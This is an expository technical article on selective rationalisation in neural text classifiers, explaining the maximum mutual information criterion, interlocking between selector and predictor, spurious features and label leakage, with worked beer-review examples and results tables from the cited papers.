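# Criteria for selecting rationales in neural classifiers

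## Classifiers that select part of the input and predict from it

A neural text classifier takes in a passage and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review, but does not by itself show which words led to that label. Selective rationalisation makes this visible by using two networks. The selector picks out a small part of the input, called the rationale, and the predictor outputs the label from the rationale alone.

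Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and later work calls it RNP after the title. They required a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. The only supervision is the label of each text, so the selector has to use the success or failure of the predictions to learn which words to pick. Dai and Goebel (2026) still use the design in *Learn from A Rationalist*, training a selector and a predictor together on film reviews and also on images, where the selector picks small square patches.

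### From review to label

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a beer review of roughly 90 words whose label for smell is positive. One sentence describes the smell: "tons of earthy aromas, grass and some lemon peel". Another describes the palate, including "lactic sourness", citrus and oak. A closing sentence sums the beer up as "nice and crisp with good drinkability". The rationale for the positive smell label should be the sentence about smell.

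The classifier receives the review as a sequence X = (x₁, …, xₗ), where each xₜ is a vector of numbers that stands for one token (a word or punctuation mark) and l is the number of tokens. The selector takes in the whole sequence and outputs, for each token, a probability of selection. A random draw from these probabilities gives the mask M = (m₁, …, mₗ), a string of ones and zeros. In the simplest version each draw is independent of the others once the text is given; Lei and colleagues also built a version in which each draw depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select phrases. The rationale is then

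Z = M ⊙ X,

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. If "lemon" gets a one, its vector passes through unchanged. If "oak" gets a zero, a vector of zeros takes its place. The predictor takes in Z and outputs a probability for each label, perhaps 0.93 for positive. Training compares this output with the reviewer's actual score and adjusts both networks.

So far nothing keeps the rationale short. As Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out, the selector could simply select everything, and the system would then be an ordinary classifier. A penalty on the mask, the regulariser, prevents this. Chang and colleagues use the following form, and so do Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*:

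Ω(M) = λ₁ · | ‖M‖₁ / l − s | + λ₂ · Σ | mₜ − mₜ₋₁ |

Here ‖M‖₁ is the number of ones in the mask, so ‖M‖₁ / l is the share of the text that the selector picked. The first term grows as this share moves away from a preset target s, the sparsity level. The second term counts the switches between zero and one in the mask, so it is smaller for unbroken phrases than for scattered words. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. Suppose the selector picks exactly the smell sentence, 15 words out of 90, and the target is 10%. The first term is then about 0.07 λ₁, and the second is 2 λ₂, for one switch on and one switch off. If the selector instead picked 15 isolated words from the middle of the review, the first term would be the same, but the second would be 30 λ₂.

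The 2016 version had no target length. It added a penalty of λ₁ for every selected word, which always favours selecting fewer. The later version also penalises selections shorter than the target, so if the relevant phrase fills 4% of a review and the target is 10%, the penalty favours selecting some extra words, whatever the rest of the objective rewards. Chang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that makes the selector pick one unbroken chunk of fixed length. They used it for the beer reviews because the older methods did much worse there with the soft penalty.

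### Training a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A mask breaks this procedure because its entries jump from zero to one instead of changing gradually. Averaging the loss over every possible mask would restore a smooth objective, but this is impractical because a 90-token review has 2⁹⁰ masks.

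Lei and colleagues sampled instead. Their method belongs to the family of policy gradients, from reinforcement learning, and rests on the identity

∇ E[cost(M)] = E[ cost(M) · ∇ log p(M | X) ],

where E is the average over masks drawn from the selector, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters, and the cost is the prediction loss plus the regulariser. The right-hand side needs only samples. The procedure draws a few masks, runs the predictor on each, and shifts probability away from the masks that cost more. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, since one number has to serve as feedback for the whole mask and does not show which word helped. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of such estimates grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled.

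The same paper offers Gumbel-softmax, the alternative that most later rationalisation work uses. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, applied it early to the model of Lei and colleagues. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the log-probabilities of "select" and "do not select". It then divides the two results by a number τ, called the temperature, and passes them through a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into shares adding up to one. If a token has a selection probability of 0.7 and the noise lowers its score for "select" by 0.3 relative to the other option, the soft mask value is 0.63 at τ = 1 and above 0.99 at τ = 0.1. Low temperatures therefore come close to a zero-or-one mask, but they make the gradients erratic, so a common compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Dai and Goebel lower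 it from 5 to 0.1.

In the "straight-through" variant, the predictor receives a mask rounded to zeros and ones, while the gradient calculation uses the soft values. The gradient is therefore only an approximation, because it belongs to a slightly different mask from the one the predictor receives. Bastings and colleagues instead used a probability distribution that assigns some probability to exactly zero and exactly one and spreads the rest continuously between them. A formula gives the expected number of selected tokens, so training can target a chosen selection rate directly.

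Even with a smooth gradient, training the selector and predictor together can trap them in a poor solution. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) gives an example with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector happens to start by picking the second, the predictor learns to use that sentence and never sees the first. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the loss is then 2. It would rise to 10 if only the selector switched to the first sentence, and to 20 if only the predictor adapted to it. Both would have to change at once to reach the lowest loss, which is 1. Training can therefore produce a poor rationale even when the objective favours a good one.

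### Information, measured on a coin

The objectives that compete to guide the selector draw on a few quantities from information theory, and a coin is enough to define them.

Entropy, written H(Y), measures how uncertain an outcome Y is. In bits, it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

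Now let someone look at a fair coin and report the result, with a report Z that is right nine times in ten. A listener who has heard the report is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(Y | Z). Mutual information is the reduction:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes mutual information as how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two variables are independent.

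Conditional mutual information, I(Y; W | Z), measures how much information a second report W adds about Y for a listener who already has the first report, Z. If the second person repeats the first, the second report adds nothing, although it would provide 0.53 bits on its own. If the second person looked at the coin independently and is wrong as often as the first, the report adds 0.21 bits. The difference matters for text, where one sentence often restates another.

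Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compare a true distribution P with a forecast Q. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ Q over outcomes that follow P. Forecast 90% heads for a coin that is in fact fair, and each head costs 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32, an average of 1.74. An honest forecast of one half would have cost 1 bit, the coin's own entropy. The excess, 0.74 bits, is the KL divergence:

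cross-entropy of P and Q = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q).

The divergence is zero only when forecast and truth agree, and it is not symmetric. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecast of 50% has a divergence of 0.53 bits.

These identities connect the training loss to the definitions. Lei and colleagues fitted numerical ratings with a squared error, but later systems mostly predict classes and train with cross-entropy. The lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach is H(Y | Z). Since H(Y) depends only on the data, a selector that lowers this minimum raises I(Y; Z).

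### Faithful, plausible, and explanations of what

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible explanations for a classifier's decisions, but these may have nothing to do with how the classifier works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

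Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility, because people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

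RNP can claim to be faithful by construction because its predictor receives only Z. If the mask stays fixed, changing an unselected word leaves Z, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* calls this property "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Soft attention, which gives each word a weight between zero and one, offers no such guarantee, because a word with a low weight can still change the output.

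Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the guarantee secures faithfulness and leaves researchers free to concentrate on plausibility. Their argument depends heavily on the condition that the mask stays fixed, because the selector has seen the whole review and its choice of tokens can itself carry information. The guarantee also does not show how the predictor uses the words it receives, or whether it uses all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that claims of inherent interpretability should be tested by the same standards as any other explanation seems safer.

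What the rationale is supposed to explain also matters. In RNP, Y is the label in the dataset, here the reviewer's opinion of the smell. Chen and colleagues use almost the same setup to explain a model that is already trained. They draw Y from that model's output, so the selected words account for the model's behaviour rather than the reviewer's score. If the trained model judges smell by the palate sentence, that sentence is the correct explanation of the model but a wrong explanation of the score. The exclusion argument does not apply here, because the trained model still takes in the full text and only a separate, newly trained network is confined to the selection. The distinction is not always clear in the literature. Chang and colleagues introduce Y as the model's output, but in their experiments Y is the reviewer's score.

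### The review datasets

Two collections of online reviews recur throughout this research. BeerAdvocate holds about 1.5 million beer reviews, 145 words long on average. Their authors rated appearance, smell, palate and taste, and the beer overall, from 0 to 5 stars. Lei and colleagues rescaled the stars to run from 0 to 1, and most later papers turn them into two classes: 0.4 and below is negative, 0.6 and above is positive, and the middle drops out. Each aspect is a separate task with its own trained model. For a small test set, human annotators marked which sentences concern which aspect. (Some papers write "aroma" for smell and "look" for appearance.)

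Reviewers who rate one aspect of a beer highly tend to rate the others highly too. The correlation between two aspects' ratings averages 63.5%, and between taste and the overall score it reaches 79.1%. Lei and colleagues worried that this would confuse the model, so they built a less correlated subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. They used linear regression to predict each aspect's rating from the other ratings and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. Chang and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, went back to the strongly correlated reviews as a harder test for the selector.

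HotelReviews comes from the travel site TripAdvisor. Bao and colleagues used its ratings for location, cleanliness and service, treating more than 3 stars as positive and fewer than 3 as negative. They had students highlight rationales in a sample of reviews for each aspect. Liu and colleagues describe the dataset's features as less correlated than those of the beer reviews.

### What a selection criterion decides

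The regulariser controls how much text the selector should pick and how scattered the pieces may be, but not which text it picks. At a sparsity level of 20%, the selector can pick about one sentence of the beer review. According to Chang and colleagues, the smell sentence, the palate sentence and the overall verdict all predict the smell score well, though only the first describes the smell. The selection criterion is the part of the training objective that determines which of these the selector picks.

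RNP selects the text from which the label is easiest to predict, a criterion called maximum mutual information (MMI). Liu and colleagues keep RNP's two networks and regulariser but no longer use the predictor's label loss to train the selector. Instead, they train it to choose a rationale such that the remaining text gives no further information about the label. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) departs further from MMI. It looks for text that the network is able to use, rather than text that can reproduce the prediction, and identifies this text by the size of the internal vector it produces.

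## Maximum mutual information and the spurious features it selects

Written as an optimisation problem, the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion that guides RNP's selector is:

maximise I(Y; Z) over masks M, with Z = M ⊙ X and M short and mostly unbroken.

The maximum mutual information criterion does not measure whether the selected text is the reason for the label. It selects the right sentence only if the most predictive text is also the reason for the label, and if training finds that text.

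### From information to a training loss

The selector cannot change H(Y), so maximising I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) is the same as minimising H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, H(Y) is 1 bit.

Computing H(Y | Z) would require the true probability of each label given each possible rationale, P(Y | Z), which nobody has. RNP uses the predictor's forecast, Q(Y | Z), instead. The average loss of that forecast splits into two terms:

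cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + D( P(Y | Z) ‖ Q(Y | Z) ).

The first term is the uncertainty that even an ideal predictor would face, and the second is the predictor's own error. With an ideal predictor only H(Y | Z) is left, so the MMI problem turns into one that gradient descent can work on:

minimise E[ −log Q(Y | Z) ] + Ω(M) over the parameters of both networks.

The squared error that Lei and colleagues used in 2016 gives a loss of the same form, but with the variance of the rating as the remaining uncertainty instead of its entropy. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, if both networks are flexible enough, the selector at the global optimum of the shared loss picks the masks that rank highest under MMI.

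Away from the optimum, the shared loss is an unreliable measure of how informative a rationale is. The predictor can reduce only the second term, while the selector affects both terms but receives only their sum as feedback. A rationale can therefore have a low loss because it is informative or because the predictor already fits it well. *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of RNP's poor selection to this ambiguity.

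The derivation also treats pairs of rationale and label as draws from one fixed distribution, P(Y, Z). Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a particular selector g produces these pairs, so the predictor learns from P(Y, Z | g). If the selector picks a word more often from positive reviews, that word can become predictive among the selected words even if it is unrelated to the label in the reviews. The two examples below avoid this complication because the selector picks the same kind of sentence from every review.

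### A hidden cause behind smell and taste

In their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues construct a small example with a spurious feature. Half of all beers come from a good brand and half from a bad one. Beers from a good brand get a favourable remark on smell 90% of the time, and likewise a favourable remark on taste. For a bad brand, both remarks are unfavourable 90% of the time. The smell label then agrees with the smell remark in 90% of reviews. If U stands for the brand, T for the taste remark, S for the smell remark and Y for the smell label, with arrows from causes to effects, the graph is

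T ← U → S → Y.

Only S is a causal feature. The taste remark T is still correlated with the label Y because the brand U influences both. U is therefore a confounder, a variable that makes two others correlated by influencing both. The route from T to Y through U is a backdoor path, meaning that it leaves T through an arrow pointing into T. This path makes T useful for predicting Y even though T has no effect on Y, so rewriting the taste remark would not change the smell label.

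How useful T is follows in three steps. A favourable taste remark means a good brand with probability 0.9, because good and bad brands are equally common. The smell remark is then favourable with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and the smell label is positive with probability

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

The entropy formula turns these probabilities into MMI scores:

| Selected text | Chance of guessing the label | H(Y \| Z) in bits | I(Y; Z) in bits |
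|---|---|---|---|
| Smell remark | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Taste remark | 0.756 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Noise, such as the bottle's colour | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Smell and taste remarks together | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

MMI ranks the single remarks correctly. The taste remark gives information about the label only through the smell remark, so it can never be more informative than the smell remark. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) expect the same order in real datasets generally, with causal features at least as informative as spurious ones and spurious ones more informative than noise.

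That generalisation holds only if the rationale has room for the whole cause. Suppose the smell label follows the majority of three separate smell remarks, each of which matches the quality of the brand in 90% of reviews. Suppose also that one taste remark matches the quality in 99%. The taste remark then agrees with the label in 96% of reviews, and any single smell remark in only 91%. If the sparsity level allows just one remark, MMI selects the taste remark.

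The last row of the table matters when the rationale has room for more than the smell remark. Once that remark is included, adding the taste remark or noise doesn't change the mutual information, so only the regulariser can keep them out.

Real reviews are probably harder than the example. If a taste label followed the taste remark as closely as the smell label follows the smell remark, the two labels would have a correlation of 0.41. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.635 between aspect ratings in real reviews. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the ratings are numbers of stars. But they suggest that remarks on the wrong and right aspects can be closer in mutual information with the label than in the example, where they have 0.20 and 0.53 bits.

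### When the better rationale has the higher loss

Even when the criterion ranks the features correctly, training can lead the selector to the wrong one. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues consider a selector that starts out on noise. They measure its pull towards another feature as the drop in loss divided by the distance the selector's parameters must travel. In the beer example, the loss falls by 0.53 bits if the selector moves to smell and by 0.20 bits if it moves to taste. The pull towards taste is therefore stronger if the parameters that select taste are less than about 37% as far away as those that select smell.

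If the predictor were always ideal, the selector would settle on taste only temporarily, because switching to smell would lower the loss by another 0.33 bits. But the predictor learns only from the text that the selector passes on. Suppose that this has always been the taste remark and that the predictor has fully adapted to it, with a loss of 0.80 bits. Since it has never been trained on smell remarks, assume that it gives each label a probability of 50% when it receives one. The loss on the smell remark is then 1 bit, of which 0.47 is real uncertainty and 0.53 is the predictor's error. Whenever the selector samples the smell remark, the loss is therefore about 0.2 bits higher than with the taste remark, and the gradient pushes the selector back to taste.

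This is the interlocking that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* described with its two sentences. In the beer example, the interlocking is weak. The smell remark gives the lower loss as soon as the predictor assigns a probability of about 60% to the label that the remark supports, and a predictor that has learned to treat "nice" as a good sign in taste remarks might reach that without any training on smell remarks. Interlocking is serious when what the predictor has learned does not carry over to unfamiliar text, or leads to confident mistakes about it.

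The same paper gives a mathematical reason why such traps can exist. Let π be the selector's probabilities for the different masks, and let L*(π) be the loss after the predictor has adapted to them as well as it can. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is just an average over masks, weighted by π. Now mix two selectors, using the first with probability β and the second with probability 1 − β. A single predictor has to serve both, and it cannot do better on either than a predictor trained for that one alone. Hence

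L*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL*(π₁) + (1 − β)L*(π₂).

A function with this property is concave, meaning that between any two points its graph lies on or above the straight line joining them. Its lowest values therefore lie at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice. Several corners can be local minima, and moving the selector from one of them to a better one raises the function's value before lowering it.

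A concave loss can have traps but doesn't have to, because a straight line is also concave. In the beer example, if a perfectly flexible predictor adapts fully after every change in the selector, the loss is 0.80(1 − q) + 0.47q, where q is the probability of picking the smell remark. This loss falls steadily as q rises, so there is no trap. A trap can occur only if the predictor cannot handle both kinds of remark well or has not yet adapted to the selector.

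### Locking the selector in on purpose

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* tests this with two altered versions of the beer task. Both rely on the fact that the first sentence of a review usually describes the beer's appearance. That sentence contains the human-marked rationale for smell in only 0.5% of the test reviews, and for palate in 0.2%.

In the first version, the predictor trained on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data) before joint training with the selector began. Nothing in the reviews changed, so any harm had to come from the predictor's head start. The second version added a clue to the first sentence, a comma or a full stop at the beginning, which matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of reviews. Even at 80%, the clue on its own was less predictive than the right sentence. RNP fared as follows:

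| Alteration | Smell: rationale F1 | Smell: first sentence selected | Palate: rationale F1 | Palate: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start of 10 epochs | 61.5 | 14.5% | 5.5 | 63.9% |
| Head start of 15 epochs | 49.3 | 31.2% | 1.3 | 83.1% |
| Head start of 20 epochs | 11.0 | 80.5% | 0.6 | 100% |
| Clue matches 70% of labels | 63.4 | 12.6% | 47.3 | 24.3% |
| Clue matches 75% of labels | 52.3 | 25.3% | 0.6 | 100% |
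| Clue matches 80% of labels | 3.4 | 99.9% | 0.6 | 100% |

The collapse is abrupt. On the palate aspect, raising the clue's reliability from 70% to 75% made the selector switch from mostly reasonable choices to the first sentence of every review.

RNP shows a milder version of the same behaviour on unaltered reviews. When trained on smell or palate, it picked the overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs. When trained on palate, it also picked the smell sentence in more than 20% of reviews during the first six epochs. It did not pick irrelevant text to a comparable extent when trained on appearance.

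The remedy in the same paper, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor that receives the whole review, with each part weighted by the selector's attention to it. This predictor therefore keeps learning about text to which the selector currently gives little weight. Under certain conditions its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Its weakness is that the loss is usually lowest when the weight is spread over several sentences, because more text carries more information. A2R therefore also penalises disagreement between the two predictors, and it trains the selector only through the second predictor and this penalty. On the unaltered reviews, rationale F1 rose from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 on smell, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 on appearance. The larger gains were on the aspects where RNP had taken a detour, which supports the diagnosis.

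One result does not fit, because A2R failed as badly as RNP on palate after a head start of 20 epochs, with an F1 of 0.6. The selector failed there even when it was trained only on the attention-based loss, which in theory has no interlocking. The paper suggests that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from. Some of RNP's own failures after long head starts may have the same cause, so the first half of the table is weaker evidence for concavity than it seems.

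### A predictor with too little to look at

*Exploring Practical Gaps* shows how quickly the range of rationales the predictor receives narrows in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues compared the selector's rationales before and after a single training step on the appearance task. After about 100 epochs, the two sets differed by around 4%, or roughly two tokens per review, and the rationales stopped improving. Accuracy on the training reviews kept rising while accuracy on held-out reviews did not, a sign that the predictor was memorising details of nearly fixed rationales.

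The same researchers tried training the predictor on random selections first, so that it could evaluate every candidate fairly, but this failed completely. They trained the predictor this way for 300 epochs, then froze it and trained the selector for another 300. Only about 18% of the words in an average review concern appearance, so a random selection is mostly noise, and the predictor learned nothing useful from it. The predictor needs the selector to narrow the text down, but training on the narrowed text leaves it unable to evaluate the alternatives.

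Their compromise is to keep the selector's choice but swap some of the selected tokens for random unselected ones during training. With 30% swapped, rationale F1 on palate rose from 51.2 to 59.9. The standard deviations across runs were 4.0 and 4.7, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but F1 rose on all six review tasks.

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R, an earlier remedy for interlocking, cannot guarantee escaping it and adds a weight that needs tuning. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that earlier remedies only reduce interlocking. They train the selector and the predictor separately and replace gradient descent with a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and varies and recombines the better ones. All these methods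 try to reach the MMI optimum more reliably, which helps only if that optimum is the right rationale.

### A tie that no optimiser can break

Chang and colleagues give an example in which it need not be. The smell remark X₁ is favourable in half of all reviews, and the smell label Y agrees with it in 90%. In this model, the reviewer settles on the label and then bases the overall verdict X₂ on it. The verdict agrees with the label in 90% of reviews. The palate remark X₃ has no direct link to the label. It matches the smell remark and the verdict when those two agree, and is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable when they differ.

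X₁ predicts the label with probability 0.9 by assumption. So does X₂, by Bayes' rule, because positive and negative labels are equally common. For X₃, take a review with a positive label. The smell remark and the verdict are both favourable with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and then the palate remark is favourable too. They differ with probability 0.18, and in half of those cases the palate remark is favourable. The total is

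0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

A cause of the label, an effect of it and a third feature each have 0.53 bits of mutual information with the label. A perfect optimiser with unlimited data would therefore have three equally good solutions, and chance details such as the starting parameters would determine which one it reached.

The problem also affects criteria other than MMI. In this example, swapping the smell remark and the verdict would not change the probability of any combination of remarks and label. Given the label, each agrees with it 90% of the time, independently of the other, and the palate remark depends on both in the same way. No criterion computed from these probabilities alone can therefore distinguish the cause from the effect. Chang and colleagues get the further information needed by comparing groups of reviews in which favourable smell remarks are more or less common.

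A longer rationale does not help either. If the rationale can include two remarks, the smell remark and the verdict together provide 0.74 bits, while the palate remark with either of them provides 0.61, so MMI still selects the verdict. If the verdict agreed with the label in 95% of reviews instead of 90%, it would provide 0.71 bits on its own, and MMI would select it over the remark that caused the label instead of scoring the two equally.

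The arrow from the label to the text, which the brand example lacks, makes this possible. Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that no such arrow exists, reasoning that annotators label finished texts and do not edit them afterwards. That describes many datasets well, but it is less convincing for beer reviews, where the same person writes the text and gives the scores, and may well have the scores in mind while writing the closing sentence. Without the arrow, a spurious remark can match the complete cause only if it carries all the information that the cause has about the label, though near-ties remain possible.

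### Telling a bad path from a tie

A wrong rationale does not show which failure produced it. In one review from the 2023 paper, the annotators marked a sentence about "a malty cherry whiff" as the reason for a positive smell label, while RNP selected only remarks on palate. The selector may have been stuck, or the palate remarks may have predicted the label as well as the smell sentence did.

Accuracy can partly test whether the selector is stuck on a worse solution, since the right text should then allow clearly better predictions. It did after the 20-epoch head start on palate, where RNP's accuracy was 75.6%, against 83.8% in normal training. The result with added punctuation is less clear, because the accuracy gap was only 2.5 points, which gives an optimiser little signal. With the clue at 80% on the smell task, RNP almost always chose the first sentence and reached 83.3%, while A2R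 chose much better rationales and reached 85.8%.

In the hotel reviews, the human-marked rationales and the selector's choices look even closer to equally informative. In their 2025 study of cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues gave RNP's trained predictor the marked rationales and found that it was sometimes much less accurate with them than with the selector's choices. They attribute the difference to the predictor's poor fit, taking it as clear that the marked text is more informative. The fit was surely poor, but on the cleanliness task, RNP's rationales contained only 48.7% of the marked words and still predicted the label with 97.2% accuracy, so perfect text could have added at most 2.8 points. Even with a well-fitted predictor, switching to the marked text would have gained the selector little, unless some of that accuracy came from signals in the choice of tokens. Training a fresh predictor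 on each kind of text would be a more direct test, but only about 200 hotel reviews per aspect are annotated.

Better optimisation can free a stuck selector but does not break a tie, while changing the data can help with both. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on a proposal by Plyler, Green and Chi (2021) to add altered copies of the training texts in which the relevant passage and the label change together while everything else stays the same. In the brand example, the taste remark agrees with the smell label in 75.6% of the original reviews and would agree in 24.4% of the copies. It would therefore agree in 50% of the combined set, so its score would fall from 0.20 bits to zero, while the smell remark would keep its 0.53 bits. Making perfect copies requires knowing in advance which passage is about smell, which would make the selector unnecessary. Plyler, Green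 and Chi therefore use imperfect copies and aim to reduce the information in the spurious text by more than they reduce the information in the relevant text.

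## Selectors that pass the label through the choice of tokens

Altered copies of the training reviews can weaken the correlation between taste remarks and smell scores, but they cannot stop the selector from creating a new correlation between the tokens it selects and the label. The selector receives the whole review, so it can infer the label and pass it to the predictor through its choice of tokens. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a reviewer who disliked a beer's smell and wrote "stale cereal grains dominate". RNP selected a single dash from the review and correctly predicted a negative label. According to the paper, the selector had learned to pick dashes from negative reviews, and the predictor had learned to check whether the rationale contained one.

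Positive reviews contain dashes too, so only the selector's decision to pick the dash predicts the label, which is label leakage through the mask. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration and describes an even simpler code, in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The one-word rationale predicts the label perfectly but doesn't explain it. Leakage also defeats the guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. If someone rewrote the remark about cereal grains, the selector might no longer pick the dash, and the prediction would change.

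### One token with the information of a whole review

Chang and colleagues' example, in which each review contains a remark about smell and an overall verdict, shows why MMI rewards such codes. The remark and the verdict each agree with the smell label in 90% of reviews, and they are independent given the label. Suppose every review also contains a comma, a dash and a full stop. The selector picks the comma if the remark and the verdict are both favourable, the dash if both are unfavourable, and the full stop if they differ.

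The remarks agree in 82% of reviews. A comma then means a positive label with probability 0.81 / 0.82, or 98.8%, and a dash means a negative label with the same probability. A full stop leaves the chances even. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Y | Z) = 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.26 bits,

so the single punctuation mark has 0.74 bits of mutual information with the label.

| Rationale | Information in the selected text itself, in bits | I(Y; Z) with this selector, in bits |
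|---|---|---|
| Smell remark, always selected | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Smell remark and verdict, always selected | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One punctuation mark, chosen by the smell remark | 0 | 0.53 |
| One punctuation mark, chosen by both remarks | 0 | 0.74 |

MMI depends only on the last column, so one punctuation mark scores higher than either remark alone and as high as both together, and it is shorter. No rationale can score higher, because Z is computed from the review and cannot contain more information about the label than the review does. In a 90-token review, the position of a single selected token can distinguish 90 messages, and a yes-or-no label needs only two.

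*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) proves a general version. It assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty grows with every selected feature. Under these assumptions, a selector trained jointly with a predictor selects at most one feature per input at the optimum. A penalty with a target length, as in later versions of RNP, removes the advantage of very short rationales, but the selector can still encode the label in its choice of an unbroken phrase of the target length.

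High accuracy shows that the predictor received information about the label. A selector can pass on that information by encoding the label in its choice of tokens as well as by selecting real evidence, so high accuracy is no evidence that a rationale explains the label.

### Planting a code

Liu and colleagues tested in 2022 whether normal training removes a code the selector has already learned, and repeated the test in 2023 as a comparison for their own criterion, MCD. Both tests used the palate aspect of the less correlated beer reviews. Before normal training, they trained the selector alone to pick the first token of every review in one class, whatever that token was, and to leave it out in the other. They stopped when this choice matched the label in more than 65%, 70% or 75% of reviews, and then trained both networks as usual.

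| Threshold for the planted code | RNP: accuracy | RNP: rationale F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: rationale F1 | MCD: accuracy | MCD: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 | 84.6 | 62.6 |
| 70% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 | 81.1 | 61.4 |
| 75% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 | 84.2 | 63.1 |

As the planted code became stronger, RNP's rationales got much worse while its accuracy rose. At the strongest setting, RNP had the highest accuracy of the three methods and by far the worst rationales. It selected 14.7% of the text, and annotators had marked 12.4% as relevant, so random words would have scored an F1 of about 13, but RNP scored only 8.8. Its accuracy was also well above the 75.5% that the planted code had reached on its own, so joint training must have made the code more predictive or found other predictive text, but it did not lead the selector back to the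 remarks on palate.

FR, the remedy from the 2022 paper, got worse more slowly. MCD hardly changed, and its paper argues that it also excludes codes in theory. The MCD figures are averages over five runs, while those for RNP and FR come from the earlier paper.

The test shows that RNP can fail to abandon a code, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one. The dash example shows that ordinary training can do so. Liu and colleagues describe a similar example from 2025, in which RNP selected only a full stop, as "cherry-picked". One plausible cause of such codes is that the predictor learns too quickly from the selector's early, nearly random choices. In the 2022 paper, RNP's rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

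### Remedies that use the full text

Most early remedies add a component with access to more than the rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the remaining text, and penalises the selector if the complement predictor succeeds. Yu and colleagues needed this partly because they also proposed a selector that first predicts the label and then uses the prediction to choose the rationale. Such a selector already has a predicted label, so it only needs to learn a way to encode that label in its choice of tokens.

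DMR (distribution matching for rationalisation) first trains an additional predictor on full texts. According to the summary by Liu and colleagues, it then pulls the rationale's prediction and internal representation towards those of the full text. Matching the predictions cannot expose a good code, because a good code leads to the same prediction as the full text, so any protection has to come from matching the representations.

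A2R's penalty for disagreement between its two predictors can also discourage codes. The second predictor receives the attention-weighted review. If it relied on smell remarks while the main predictor relied on dashes, the two would sometimes disagree and incur the penalty. However, the attention weights come from a network that has seen the whole review, so in principle they could carry a code too.

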